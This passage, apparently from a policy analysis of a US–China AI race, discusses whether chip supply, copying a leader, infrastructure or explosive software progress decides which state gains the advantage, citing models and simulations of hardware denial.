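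These figures are about which state ends up richer. A state that reached superintelligence first and could turn it into military power at once might win before its rival's hardware made much difference. If it couldn't, it would resemble China as Heim described it in 2025 in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought America's advantage in the number and quality of its chips would still play an extraordinary part in economic growth and technological leadership.

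A state with plenty of hardware but weaker researchers can copy its rival, which is often cheaper than inventing. Montgomery and Lieberman list free-riding on the pioneer's investments among the advantages of arriving late. But copying can at best bring a state level with its rival. In Gan's model, a follower that keeps working while the leader pauses for three years overtakes the leader and then has nobody left to copy. The original leader still finishes first, less than four months after the pause ends.

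Sytsma thinks that China could gain an economic advantage without the best models, because it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale, and that export controls aimed only at frontier AI may therefore not be enough. China would still need enough chips, or AI that needed far fewer of them, because power stations and data centre buildings are of little use for AI without chips.

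An advantage in hardware is also easier for a rival to attack. In the simulations, strong denial stopped nearly all the runs that depended on reinvestment but few of those with self-reinforcing progress. A state that relies on its hardware therefore has to protect its supplies throughout the race, while one whose software is improving explosively may need to protect them only until the explosion is well under way.
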